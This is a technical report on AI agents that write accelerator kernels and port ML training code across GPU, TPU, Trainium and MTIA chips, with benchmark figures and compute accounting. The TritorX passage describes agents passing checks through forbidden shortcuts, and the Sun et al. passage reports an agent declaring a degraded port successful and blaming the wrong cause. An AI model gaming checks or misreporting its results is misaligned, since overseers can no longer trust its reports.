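One MaxKernel result concerns training. MaxKernel wrote kernels for the forward and backward passes of Gated DeltaNet, a layer in the open language model Qwen3-Next, and cut their combined time from 84.5 milliseconds to 18.0. Most of the saving came from the backward pass, which became roughly nine times as fast, while the forward pass fell only from 17.1 milliseconds to 10.5. The baseline was a standard JAX implementation, not a hand-written Pallas kernel. For a type of attention that DeepSeek's models use, which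 already had a hand-written Pallas kernel, MaxKernel reduced the time by less than 9%. An agent is therefore most useful for new kinds of layer, which researchers are also likely to try.

All of this work ran on one chip. Neither JAXBench nor MaxKernel's evaluation covers the communication between chips that a large training run needs.

### AccelOpt and the share of peak on Trainium

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked in *AccelOpt* whether language-model agents could speed up Trainium kernels without expert advice about the chip. A planner reads a kernel and its profile and proposes one change, and an executor writes the code. A summariser turns the clearest speedups and slowdowns into short lessons, with the relevant code, for the planner to use in the next round.

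Each round of AccelOpt starts from six kernels. The planner makes twelve plans for each, and the executor tries every plan twice, which gives 144 new kernels. AccelOpt runs these on Trainium, checks their output against a CPU result, and takes six of the fastest into the next round. After 16 rounds it has tried up to 2,304 kernels for one task.

The 14 tasks come from language models and include both training and inference. Amazon's Neuron compiler generated most of the starting kernels, and the researchers wrote or adapted four. Instead of reporting only speedups, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared each kernel's measured time *t* with the shortest time that the hardware allows:

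$$\text{share of peak} = \frac{1}{t}\,\max\left(\frac{\text{bytes}}{\text{bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{matrix operations}}{\text{peak matrix rate}},\ \frac{\text{other operations}}{\text{peak rate for those}}\right)$$

The byte count includes each input and output once. The three kinds of work can happen at the same time, so the slowest one sets the limit. In the TPU example above, the limit is the 0.60 milliseconds of matrix arithmetic, and a kernel that takes 1.2 milliseconds reaches 50% of peak.

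On Trainium 1, the kernels averaged 49% of peak before AccelOpt's search and 61% after it. On Trainium 2, the average rose from 45% to 59%. Gains varied widely between kernels. Some stopped improving because they had already reached more than 80% of peak. One small matrix multiplication barely improved because its inner dimension was 64, while the hardware works in units of 128, which left part of the matrix engine idle. Attention heads of dimension 64 cause the same problem on TPUs.

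Some of the best changes concerned where data was kept. In a kernel that combined a matrix multiplication with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the compiler's version had to keep certain tiles between loops. These did not fit on the chip, so the kernel wrote them to main memory and read them back. AccelOpt first removed these transfers by recomputing the tiles. It later reorganised the loops so that the kernel needed neither the transfers nor the recomputation.

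AWS had published three versions of a kernel for a layer in Mamba models, the fastest of which reached 52.7% of peak. AccelOpt started from the slowest, at 28.4%, and reached 54.6% with a different loop order.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran AccelOpt on open models. The tokens for all 14 tasks cost about $223, compared with $5,807 for repeatedly giving Claude Sonnet 4 the same prompt, and both methods improved the kernels by a similar amount. These figures exclude the Trainium time needed to run thousands of candidate kernels. AccelOpt's stored lessons made the search 16–17% cheaper but hardly improved the final kernels, so most of the benefit came from building on the best kernels from each round.

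### Autocomp

Autocomp, from the University of California, Berkeley, also separates planning from writing code, but it gives its models more help. The planner chooses from a list of known optimisations, and Autocomp hides much of the list at random each time so that the plans differ. For *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* (2025), Hong, Bhatia and colleagues also selected the relevant Trainium instructions by hand for each task and put the documentation for those instructions in the prompt. They used OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.

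On six kernels from AWS's tutorials, Autocomp's versions were on average 1.36 times as fast as AWS's optimised ones and 13.52 times as fast as PyTorch code compiled with the Neuron compiler. No kernel can exceed 100% of peak, so the compiled code must have averaged about 7% of peak or less. AccelOpt's starting kernels ran at a far higher share of peak, though most of them also came from that compiler. How much an agent can gain over the compiler therefore depends greatly on the operator and on how the code reaches the compiler.

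A second group of nine kernels came from AWS's own kernel engineers. Autocomp sped these up by an average of 1.9 times, or about 1.4 times if one convolution with a speedup of 17.37 times is excluded. That convolution had used tiles too large for the on-chip memory. Autocomp made them smaller, which stopped the transfers to main memory. It then changed the loop order so that the same filter served several inputs, and finally enlarged the tiles again along a different dimension.

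*How we made attention 45% faster on AWS Trainium* (An and Hong, 2026) describes one search in detail. The search started from AWS's tutorial kernel for attention, on sequences of 4,096 tokens with a head dimension of 64.

| Version | Time |
|---|---|
| AWS's tutorial kernel | 0.558 ms |
| Exponentials, their sum and a format conversion in one instruction | 0.437 ms |
| Inputs loaded in one loop, and one rearrangement moved to another engine | 0.424 ms |
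| Intermediate results stored in bf16 | 0.399 ms |
| Final multiplication reordered to avoid rearranging data | 0.385 ms |

More than two-thirds of the saving came from the first change. The old kernel calculated the exponentials, stored them, read them back to add them up, and read them again to convert them to bf16. Trainium can calculate, sum and convert them with a single instruction. Using it moved the addition from one engine to another that was already busy, but both finished sooner because much less data passed between them. Without information about this instruction, a model would have no basis for proposing the change.

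Unlike the other changes, the bf16 step gives up precision for speed. The kernel's mixed-precision setting permits this, but a port for training would need a new gradient check. An and Hong also point out that AWS has since withdrawn the tutorial and had probably not tuned it for recent chips, which made it easier to beat.

AWS's *Stop hand-tuning kernels* (2026) introduced tools that let coding agents in Claude and in Kiro, Amazon's programming environment, write, debug and profile NKI kernels. AWS hopes that developers who know another chip can learn Trainium in days instead of months. AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* recommends first checking a library of ready-made kernels, so an agent may not need to write one.

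### Tuning the compiler instead of replacing its code

MaxKernel, AccelOpt and Autocomp all write kernels that replace the compiler's output. An agent can also leave the program unchanged and change how the compiler treats it.

The simplest way to speed up a kernel is to choose the compiler's settings. The version of Triton for Meta's MTIA chip has one option that enlarges the on-chip buffers, so that more operations can run at the same time, and another that assigns data transfers to one core and arithmetic to another. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Qin et al., 2025) describes a Meta system that tries such options along with different tile sizes. The paper attributes several of the system's large speedups to these searches and to simple changes in memory access.

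This kind of search doesn't always need a language model. Tschand and colleagues tuned the experts' TPU kernels by trying 203 combinations of block sizes, and one ran 2.79 times as fast as it did with its default settings.

A second way is to rewrite the intermediate code that a compiler produces between source and machine instructions. MTIA's compiler can output this code as C++ just before its last stage. If a kernel crashes or gives wrong values, KernelEvolve's agent reads the C++ and looks for faults such as missing synchronisation. It can then edit the C++ and run it within seconds, without repeating the full compilation. A working fix still has to be added to the source or the compiler, because otherwise the next compilation would produce the old C++ again.

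Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps or rejects each change based on an automatic test. It edited XLA's intermediate code for an attention kernel and made the kernel 32% faster. The kernel was used to serve a finished model on GPUs, not to train one.

Google's matrix multiplication kernel for TPUs needs a tile size for each matrix shape, and engineers had written a formula to choose it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better formula using half of a collection of real shapes, and Google tested the result on the other half. The new formula made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%.

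The two figures are consistent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so if this saves 1% of the whole run, the kernel originally took up only about 5% of the run. A 1% saving is still useful when a run occupies thousands of chips, but it is much smaller than the kernel's speedup might suggest.

A better rule can help with untried shapes, while tuning a single kernel has to start again when the shape changes. MaxKernel's tuning sub-agent and KernelEvolve both search for settings kernel by kernel. KernelEvolve can store its results and start from an earlier kernel for a similar operator, which recovers part of the advantage of a general rule. AlphaEvolve's code was not public when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wrote their paper, and Tschand and colleagues left it out of their comparison, so neither paper shows how it compares with the newer agents on the same tasks.

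### Hundreds of operators for Meta's own chip

Missing operators are a bigger problem than speed on a new in-house chip. PyTorch programs call hundreds of operators, and a model that needs one the chip lacks must run that step elsewhere or wait until the operator is supported. At Meta, when a model on MTIA needed data preparation that the chip could not do, separate CPU servers had to do it. Liao and colleagues report that in one such case, the 99th-percentile response time rose from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

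Meta's TritorX generates missing operators in bulk. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 568 operators from PyTorch's test suite. For each one, the model receives the operator's documentation and three example kernels, then writes a Triton kernel and the Python code that calls it. A program checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, compiles it, runs it on an MTIA chip and compares the results with a CPU's. The model receives any errors and can try again, for up to three sessions of 15 attempts each.

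TritorX needs to check for shortcuts because an agent could implement one operator by calling another that doesn't exist on the chip yet, or by sending the work back to the host computer. It rejects both and gives the model the reason. Removing this check lowered the success rate, partly because the check also catches Triton features that MTIA lacks.

TritorX produced working kernels for 481 of the 568 operators (84.7%) across many runs with different models and settings. Hammond and colleagues counted an operator only if it passed all its tests, and the operators together had more than 20,000 tests. The best single run in their comparison of settings used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and reached 72.0%. A run on 200 MTIA chips finished 95% of its work in two hours, but the most difficult operators could take another six to eight.

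The list of 568 operators excludes those that use complex numbers, which MTIA doesn't support, and those that generate random numbers, because the chip's numbers wouldn't match the reference's. Training often needs random numbers, for example for dropout, so a laboratory would have to supply and test the random-number operators separately.

Hammond and colleagues also recorded every operator that one small language model and three recommendation models used in a training step, including the backward pass. TritorX covered 80–87% of each model's operators, so none of the models could run entirely on the generated kernels, but engineers would have far fewer left to write. Among the kernels that had passed PyTorch's tests, 80–84% also worked with the models' real inputs, and further repair raised this to 87–100%.

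The system can be used before a chip exists. In a single run on a simulator of a future MTIA generation, it covered 73.1% of the operators. Hammond and colleagues passed the failures on to the engineers designing the compiler and the chip, who could still act on them. The researchers did not tune the kernels for speed, so the chip can run many programs, but possibly slowly.

### KernelEvolve in production

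KernelEvolve aims for speed, and Meta uses it continuously. According to Liao and colleagues, it writes kernels for hundreds of recommendation models that serve billions of people, on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on Meta's own MTIA chips. They estimate that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one platform, and say that KernelEvolve reduces this to hours. Engineers still have to maintain the tests, the profiling tools and a knowledge base of more than 100 documents.

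KernelEvolve treats each kernel as a node in a growing tree. In one set of tests, it wrote ten versions independently, then spent 40 more steps using errors and profiles to improve the promising ones. The language model's work doesn't need an accelerator, so KernelEvolve sends each finished kernel to a shared pool of chips for testing. If each agent held a chip throughout, the chip would be idle for most of each 8-to-12-minute step.

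KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for 160 basic operators on all three of its test platforms: NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and the third generation of MTIA. This is a higher success rate than TritorX's 84.7%, but KernelEvolve was tested on fewer operators, which Liao and colleagues describe as relatively simple.

The papers on Meta's two systems differ on whether models need documentation. Hammond and colleagues got their best results from simple prompts without any MTIA manual, while Liao and colleagues say that models without one write ordinary GPU code that fails on the chip. The systems' different goals probably explain this. MTIA's compiler gives detailed error messages, which are often enough to lead a model to a correct kernel, but they don't cover features the model never tried to use. For example, MTIA has an 8-by-8 grid of processing elements that can pass data directly to their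 neighbours, so one element can read a block from memory and pass it on. A kernel that doesn't use this feature can be correct but slow. On TPUs, where the error messages leave out important rules, Tschand and colleagues found that documentation also helped with correctness.

Across Meta's uses of KernelEvolve, speedups over PyTorch ranged from 1.25 to 17 times. The highest was for a training operation on MTIA, the backward pass of a layer that rescales its inputs. Most of the other published examples are from recommendation models, and MTIA is mainly used to serve such models, so the results are weaker evidence about training a large language model on an in-house chip.

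Such figures depend heavily on the baseline and the layer's shape. For a convolution on the H100, at the largest batch size tested and with 16-bit numbers, KernelEvolve's kernel was 2.30 times as fast as PyTorch's standard operator but only 1.62 times as fast as a well-known workaround that engineers would probably have used anyway. When the layer had eight times as many channels, the kernel ran at about half the speed of the workaround. A researcher who changes a layer's width may therefore have to repeat the search or return to PyTorch's version.

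## What a full training run needs beyond kernels

Fast kernels handle the arithmetic on one chip. A training run also has to hold far more data in memory than serving the model does, combine the work of many chips at every step, and keep running for weeks even when some chips fail. A porting agent often works on a single server, typically with eight accelerators, where it can test only some of these requirements.

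| What training adds | What an agent can test on one machine | What needs a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Backward kernels | Gradients and speed, one operation at a time | Almost nothing |
| Stored activations | Memory use of a few layers | Peak memory once the layers are spread over many machines |
| Optimiser state | One update, and saving and reloading the state | Dividing the state among many chips, and dividing it again when their number changes |
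| Gradient exchange | Correct sums, and speed within the machine | Network speed, congestion, and overlap with the arithmetic |
| Recovery from failures | A restart after the agent stops a process on purpose | Rare hardware faults and network errors |

### Memory, exchange and failures

A program that serves a model can discard each layer's results, called activations, once the next layer has used them. Training has to keep them for the backward pass and also store several numbers for every parameter. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov et al., 2025) gives the sizes for Zyphra, which trains its models on AMD hardware. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in bf16, 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy, and 4 or 8 bytes for running averages of past gradients, depending on the optimiser. For a model with 8.3 billion parameters, this comes to between 83 and 116 gigabytes,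 before gradients and activations. Serving the same model takes about 17 gigabytes for the weights.

AMD projected how much memory the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model would use on one of the 32 GPUs that share it. It estimated 20 gibibytes for the weights, 95 for the activations, and 143 for the 32-bit gradients and optimiser state. The total of 258 gibibytes would leave about 4% of the GPU's memory free. An agent can make such a projection on one machine, but the true peak depends on how the program divides the layers among the GPUs. AMD's projection assumed one more layer on that GPU than the final layout had, and it was about 15 gibibytes above the measured peak.

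On one machine, an agent can check that a gradient exchange gives the right sums and can find some speed problems. Anthony and colleagues point out that most training software is written for machines with a central switch, like NVIDIA's, where a group of GPUs of any size can exchange data at full speed. In a machine with eight MI300X GPUs, each pair instead has its own link of 64 gigabytes a second. A GPU can therefore exchange data at 448 gigabytes a second with all seven others, but at only 64 with a single partner. For this reason, Zyphra's initial rule was to split work across all eight GPUs or not at all. The network between machines is harder to test. For example, Meta reduced the delay in one common exchange by 40% on 128 GPUs, and measuring that takes 16 machines.

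The frequency of failures depends even more on scale. Suppose a GPU fails on average once in five years. A machine with eight GPUs would have a failure about every seven and a half months, while a cluster with 4,000 would have one about every 11 hours. An agent can practice a restart on one machine, but it could wait months for a real fault.

During Zyphra's run, network cards sometimes reset themselves and froze training for 60 to 200 seconds, so the engineers set long timeouts to keep the program from aborting. The loss also jumped suddenly about once a week, which Anthony and colleagues traced to a single GPU that silently corrupted data. Until they found it, their software restarted the run from a checkpoint whenever it detected a jump.

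Meta's software tests directly for silent corruption by repeating training steps and comparing checksums of the results. A vote among the GPUs in a machine identifies the one that disagrees with the others, and the software takes the machine out of service. On new machines, this check catches more than twice as many corruption faults as AMD's own tool, according to Zhang and colleagues. Silent corruption is especially troublesome during a port because a broken chip and an incorrect kernel can cause the same jump in the loss.

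### NVIDIA habits in Meta's models, kernels and network

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed public account of moving large-scale training from NVIDIA to AMD GPUs. They focus on recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on. These models combine embedding tables, which are very large tables of numbers describing users and items, with a network that computes how users and items interact. Most of Meta's training jobs for these models use 8 to 128 GPUs.

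Some of the models' settings had been chosen for NVIDIA GPUs. The B200 in Meta's machines has 180 gigabytes of memory, and the MI350X has 288. To fit on the B200, a program may use small batches, or discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass. On the MI350X, these measures often waste time. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, the B200 had to recompute many activations and processed 71.5 examples a second, while the MI350X kept them all and processed 96.4.

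Meta made training of a feed-ranking model 1.26 times as fast by enlarging the batch, stopping the recomputation and changing where the embedding tables were stored. Better kernels brought the total to 1.5 times, so the direct port had been running at two-thirds of the speed the chip could reach. A larger batch can change how a model learns, so a researcher who wants to repeat an earlier experiment exactly has to give up that part of the gain.

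The kernels lost the most speed on the MI350X when many threads added to one shared counter. The B200 handles these additions in a single cache. The MI350X consists of eight smaller chips, each with its own cache, and the caches have to coordinate every addition. Kernels in which many threads competed for one counter could run more than ten times slower than on the B200.

One such kernel checks 13.8 million table lookups and counts the invalid ones. In the original, each thread that found an error added its count to a shared total, which could mean about a million additions per batch. In the new version, each block of 1,024 threads first sums its counts in on-chip memory, in ten rounds, and then one thread adds the result to the shared total, which reduces the additions to that total to about a thousand. With 10% of the lookups invalid, the time fell from 9.0 milliseconds to 2.1. The original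 kernel gave correct answers, so only profiling could have revealed the problem.

Other habits cost less or were harder to remove:

| NVIDIA habit | Problem on the MI350X | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels for groups of 32 threads | Short table rows leave part of a 64-thread group idle | Pack several rows into one group | One lookup kernel runs 1.16–1.24 times as fast |
| Matrix multiplication in TF32 | The chip has no hardware for this format | Emulate it with three bf16 multiplications | Still slower than the B200 |
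| TorchInductor's limits on register use | Tiles are smaller than the chip allows | Raise the limit and try more tile shapes | Three kinds of kernel take 3.5–11.7% less time on standard models |

AMD's matrix multiplication library chose kernels from a table of matrix shapes that engineers had tuned in advance, but one recommendation model can use thousands of shapes. Meta and AMD replaced the table with Origami, a formula that estimates the calculation and memory time for each possible tile size and picks the fastest. This takes microseconds and reaches 93% of the efficiency of exhaustive tuning, so a researcher can change a layer's width without waiting for a new tuning search.

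The 128-byte writes were one of several problems in the network software. The communication kernels also took up too much of each GPU during computation. Meta cut the number of parallel channels from 64 to 48 and rearranged the threads, which sped up the two main ways of summing gradients by 48% and 63%.

After these changes, Zhang and colleagues compared ten production models on equal numbers of GPUs with equal batch sizes. The MI350X's geometric mean speed was 101.2% of the B200's. Individual models ranged from 82% to 130%, and six of the ten were slower on the MI350X. The slowest relied heavily on TF32.

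The comparison reflects Meta's own machines. Meta limits the B200 to 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000 so that it can be cooled with air, while the MI350X gets its full 1,000 watts. A laboratory with standard B200 machines might therefore see a less favourable result for AMD.

Language models are also a harder test because they depend heavily on matrix multiplication. In the recommendation models, matrix multiplication took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X, and AMD's advantage came mostly from hand-written Triton kernels and embedding tables. Zhang and colleagues leave performance figures for Meta's language models to later work.

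Across tens of models that Meta trains on both makers' chips, the training loss differed by at most 0.3% between the two. In the earlier loss-curve example, a 0.3% gap would be two and a half times the spread between seeds.

### How much of Meta's port agents did

At Meta, after HIPIFY had translated the CUDA code, agents compiled it and fixed the errors until the build succeeded. If a little-used CUDA library had no AMD version, they could write substitutes for the missing functions. They also tuned kernels, using KernelEvolve and instructions that engineers had written from their own work on the MI350X.

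The best example of the tuning is a backward pass for attention on texts and histories of varying length, which took 32 milliseconds on the MI350X, about twice as long as on the B200. Profiling showed that most of the time was spent adding to shared gradients. The agent matched this to one of the engineers' instructions and rewrote the kernel so that each group of threads summed its gradients privately and stored them once. This cut the time to 14 milliseconds, 15–20% less than on the B200, and made training the whole model 25% faster.

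Zhang and colleagues report a success rate above 80% on dozens of production Triton kernels and a tenfold reduction in development time. They give no figure for the share of the whole port that agents did, and they do not credit agents with Origami, the network repairs, the work on the Shampoo optimiser or the changes to the models. The agents' most valuable fix also depended on people first finding out why shared additions are slow on this chip. Such knowledge can be reused once it is written down, though. The same instruction made some summing kernels on Meta's MTIA chip about ten times as fast.

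### DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the MI355X, step by step

DeepSeek released V4-Flash, an open mixture-of-experts model, in April 2026. It has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. AMD added the model to Primus, its training software, which is based on NVIDIA's open library Megatron-LM. The model's unusual design broke assumptions in that library:

| Usual design | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
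|---|---|
| Every layer uses the same kind of attention | Two layers read only the last 128 tokens, and the other 41 alternate between two ways of compressing earlier text |
| Attention uses separate keys and values | One list of 512 numbers serves as both, for all 64 heads |
| Each layer adds its result to one running stream | Four parallel streams, which the model mixes around every layer's two parts |
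| A learned router chooses the experts | The first three layers choose them with a fixed hash |

These assumptions concern the model, not NVIDIA's chips, so Megatron-LM would have needed similar changes on a B200. The case is therefore evidence more about getting a new model running on AMD hardware than about moving code off CUDA.

AMD's engineers first described the model in configuration files. One line in these files selects the new attention code. Without that line, Primus would use the new values to build a model with the older DeepSeek-V3 architecture. The engineers also kept a slow version in plain PyTorch as a reference for testing.

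The next job was to fuse small operations. One step repeatedly rescales a 4×4 matrix, and the unfused version launched 39 kernels to do it. The fused version keeps the matrix in registers and uses one kernel for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. AMD wrote about ten such replacements, which together nearly doubled training speed and freed 22 GB of memory.

The attention kernels went through three versions, written in Triton, Gluon (a lower-level dialect of Triton) and FlyDSL. Backward passes were the larger problem. For the most demanding kind of attention, the final forward kernel takes 0.53 milliseconds, while the backward pass takes 2.55 milliseconds, down from 5.93 milliseconds in Triton. The backward pass consisted of three kernels, each slow for a different reason, so AMD had to tune them separately before merging some of the work.

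AMD then measured the effect of each change on four machines with 32 GPUs:

| Change, added to those above it | TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 439.5 |
| Fused small operations | 875.4 |
| Attention in Gluon | 917.0 |
| Attention in FlyDSL | 954.3 |
| Dedicated kernels for sending tokens to experts | 966.5 |
| One kernel for all the experts on a chip | 1,042.6 |
| Sending and expert arithmetic in the same kernel | 1,167.2 |
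| New division of layers, no recomputation | 1,378.8 |

The last step involved no new kernel. The model's 43 layers run in four stages, and the final stage also has to predict extra tokens and compute the loss. Moving two of its layers to earlier stages made training 9.1% faster, and keeping all activations instead of recomputing some made it 7.6% faster. Together, the two changes made it 18.1% faster. Keeping all activations needs at least 35 gigabytes more per GPU, which was available only because the earlier kernels had freed memory. AMD had to search for the best division of layers again whenever a kernel changed, and an agent with one machine could not have measured which division was best.

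The TFLOP/s figures overstate utilisation as language-model researchers usually define it. A step processes about 1.05 million tokens in 8.5 seconds, or roughly 3,900 tokens per second per GPU, so AMD's final figure implies 358 billion operations per token. Counting six operations for each of the 13 billion active parameters gives only 78 billion, and attention adds about 8 billion according to AMD's kernel timings. By that count, the run reaches about 13% of the MI355X's peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, compared with 55% by AMD's figure. The 3.1-fold improvement holds either way because every row measures the same training step.

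AMD compared the attention kernels with the plain PyTorch version and found the forward and backward passes numerically correct in bf16. The whole-model runs lasted only ten steps and forced an even spread of tokens among the experts. They measure speed and cannot show whether the model learns properly. They also used the AdamW optimiser, whereas DeepSeek trained most of the model with Muon. The part that selects earlier text for attention was not trained, a setting that AMD calls wrong for pretraining from scratch.

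Much of the kernel work resembles what agents have done elsewhere, but AMD does not say whether agents helped here.

### ZAYA1 as a complete run

Unlike the DeepSeek case, Zyphra's ZAYA1 models are an example of training from start to finish. Zyphra trained ZAYA1-base, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters (760 million active per token), on MI300X GPUs with AMD network cards. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe a later model trained on about 14 trillion tokens through pretraining, a middle phase with longer texts, and supervised fine-tuning, all on the same kind of hardware. They do not claim that the reinforcement learning that followed also used this hardware.

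The finished model matches or exceeds DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model from 2025, on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. Serious errors in the port would have made those scores unlikely. But Zyphra did not train the same model on NVIDIA GPUs for comparison, so a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

The optimiser needed the most new code. Zyphra used Muon, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so a custom HIP kernel computes one half and copies it to the other, which saves about half the arithmetic. Muon also needs the whole gradient matrix, but the program divides its optimiser state among many GPUs. The version Zyphra started from gathered every matrix on every GPU, which took almost as much extra memory as the entire optimiser state. A kernel test on a single chip would not have revealed this problem. Since the division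 cuts at most two matrices per GPU, Anthony and colleagues had each GPU exchange only the missing pieces with its neighbours.

The MI300X's 192 gigabytes of memory made ZAYA1's training run simpler than most large ones, because every GPU held a complete copy of the weights during the main part of pretraining and only the optimiser state was divided. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too large for each GPU to hold a full copy. Washbourne and colleagues leave much larger models, and other ways of splitting them, to future work. Anthony and colleagues present the kernels as their own work, so ZAYA1 is evidence that AMD hardware can support a complete training run, but not that an agent can prepare one.

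### Agents that ported whole training programs

No laboratory has published a case in which an agent ported a large training program, including its communication and recovery software, to another maker's chips. The closest published case is much smaller. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) describes how Claude Code moved ten PyTorch research projects from an NVIDIA L4 GPU to a Google TPU. Most fine-tune or compress existing models, and each had an experiment that fits on one chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

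Eight of the ten ports preserved the project's goal. In five of them, the original paper's main claim still held on the TPU. In the other three, the original code had already missed the published result on the GPU, and the TPU result matched the GPU result. Of the remaining two ports, one ran to the end but produced a compressed model with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% on the GPU, and the other never completed a run.

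The agent's work took a median of 1.9 hours and $9.74 in tokens per project, excluding test runs and an average of 2.4 human interventions. A finished training run cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much on the TPU as on the GPU, and only three projects kept their goal while training faster and more cheaply on the TPU.

Of 70 attempts to run the projects, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures gave no error message. The most common cause was slow execution, often because the program kept recompiling or waiting for the host computer. The agent often stopped slow runs on its own, but it never stopped a run because its numerical results were drifting. To detect drift, it relied on a short comparison with the GPU, which raised six false alarms and caught one real error.

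When Sun and colleagues moved one of the successful ports from one TPU chip to four, the program finished without an error and the agent reported success, but accuracy was 84.89%, down from 86.53% on the GPU. The likely cause was gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient if its length exceeds a limit, here 1. The original program averaged the gradients of all the examples before clipping, but on four chips an unchanged library clipped each chip's gradient before averaging.

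Suppose a model has two weights, one chip's gradient is (4, 0), and the other three chips each have (0, 1):

| Order | Before the last step | Final gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then clip | Average of (1, 0.75), with length 1.25 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Clip, then average | (1, 0) on one chip, (0, 1) on three | (0.25, 0.75) |

The original update mostly changes the first weight, and the ported one mostly changes the second. The two orders are the same on a single chip, so no single-chip test could have found the fault. The agent blamed the TPU's use of bf16, but the one-chip port also used bf16 and matched the GPU. An early comparison with the GPU run would have exposed the problem, because after 500 of 36,816 steps accuracy was 54.3% on four chips and 73.1% on the GPU. The agent had instructions to make such a comparison in the other ten experiments, but not in this one.

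The choice of software also mattered. Google and Meta released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026, and Sun and colleagues used it for another version of the same project. This version trained 1.86 times as fast as the GPU version and cost 25% less. The agent did not have to change any of the original files. Accuracy was 0.16 points lower, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with one run on each chip.

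Agents have also translated whole programs between frameworks, which is a different task but a common step towards TPUs. In *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning*, Liang, Ingram and colleagues (2026) used a Google system to convert ten PyTorch repositories to JAX. Human experts judged four of them fully equivalent in their numerical results, but the worst reached only 57%. The system's automatic tests compare forward passes, so they would miss a wrong gradient. Two other papers describe a change of framework but not of chip. Google's *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026) reports that agents sped up the migration of models from TensorFlow to JAX by a factor of 6.4 to 8. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) covers work up to full-scale training after a move from TensorFlow to PyTorch.

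Anthropic's inference work on the MI355X covered prompt processing for one model, Downing reports, so it tested none of the five things that training adds. It suggests that an agent could supply the forward pass and repair the build, and Meta's attention kernel suggests that agents can handle backward passes too. An agent can test this work on a few chips and get results within minutes. Testing gradient exchange, sharded optimiser state and recovery requires many machines at once, and results come much more slowly.

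## How much experiment compute a port adds

Experiment compute is the useful computation a laboratory can spend on research runs rather than on serving customers. How much a port adds depends on how many chips it makes usable, how well they run, and what the laboratory would have done without it, so a port can pass every check and still add little.

### The accounting

Over a given period, a laboratory's experiment compute is

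$$C = \sum_i N_i \times P_i \times U_i \times T_i - V$$

For each type of chip *i*, *N* is the number of chips available for research, *P* is the peak rate of one chip, *U* is its utilisation, and *T* is how long the laboratory has experiments that can run on it. *V* is the computation used for porting and validation, including the agents' tests and the comparison runs on both kinds of chip.

The laboratories in the following examples are hypothetical, and all their chips have the same peak rate. One "full chip" is the compute of a chip running at 100% of its peak, so 10,000 GPUs at 40% utilisation equal 4,000 full chips.

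### Idle chips

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs at 40% utilisation and has 5,000 idle chips of another make with the same peak throughput. An agent ports the training code, which then runs on the other chips at 30% utilisation. The GPUs already provide the equivalent of 4,000 fully utilised chips, and the port adds the equivalent of 1,500 more, a gain of 37.5%.

Porting uses little compute compared with what it adds. If agents use 500 of the new chips for four weeks, and comparison runs use 1,000 of the NVIDIA GPUs for two weeks, the laboratory gives up 1,400 full-chip weeks. The new chips provide 78,000 full-chip weeks over a year, so porting uses less than 2% of the compute it adds in that time.

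Utilisation and the supply of suitable experiments matter more. At 4% utilisation, the same chips would add only 5% to experiment compute. At 30% utilisation, but with enough suitable experiments to fill only 60% of their time, they would add 22.5%. If experiments filled all their time, tuning the port from 30% utilisation to the NVIDIA GPUs' 40% would raise the gain from 37.5% to 50%.

Few laboratories leave 5,000 expensive chips idle. More realistically, a laboratory has money to spend but its usual supplier has sold out. A port lets it buy chips that it could not otherwise use, and the gain is the same as from porting to idle chips it already owned, as long as the money had no better use.

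### An earlier start

Now suppose the laboratory's engineers would have ported the code anyway. They would have needed nine months, and agents need one. The agents' contribution is eight extra months of work from the new chips:

| Period | Engineers only, full-chip months | With agents, full-chip months | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 52,500 | 64,500 | 23% |
| Second year | 66,000 | 66,000 | None |
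| Four years | 250,500 | 262,500 | 4.8% |

A laboratory that counted a 37.5% gain for every year would therefore greatly overstate how much compute the agents had added. The engineers also gain eight months for other work, but this is extra labour rather than extra compute.

The head start is even smaller if the laboratory orders its chips far in advance, because engineers who can begin the port on an earlier model of the chip, or on a few samples, may finish it before most of the chips arrive.

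### One budget for two kinds of chip

A laboratory with a fixed budget or power supply has to give up some of one chip to get more of another. The port is then worth only the difference in useful compute per dollar or per watt. Suppose chip A runs the laboratory's code at 40% utilisation and chip B, after a port, at 30%:

| Limit | All chip A | All chip B | Gain from the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million, with A at $40,000 and B at $30,000 | 6,000 full chips | 6,000 full chips | None |
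| $600 million, with A at $40,000 and B at $25,000 | 6,000 full chips | 7,200 full chips | 20% |
| 15 megawatts, with 1 kilowatt per chip | 6,000 full chips | 4,500 full chips | None, because the laboratory stays with A |

If A and B have equal peak rates, the port adds experiment compute only if B costs less than three-quarters as much as A. Better kernels would raise that limit, for example to 90% if B reached 36% utilisation.

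In Meta's comparison, the MI350X and the B200 trained the company's recommendation models at almost the same speed per GPU. But if both ran at their power limits, 1,000 watts for the MI350X and 750 watts for the B200, the MI350X did about 24% less work per watt. Porting to the MI350X would therefore have added compute for a laboratory that was short of chips, but might have added none for one that was short of power.

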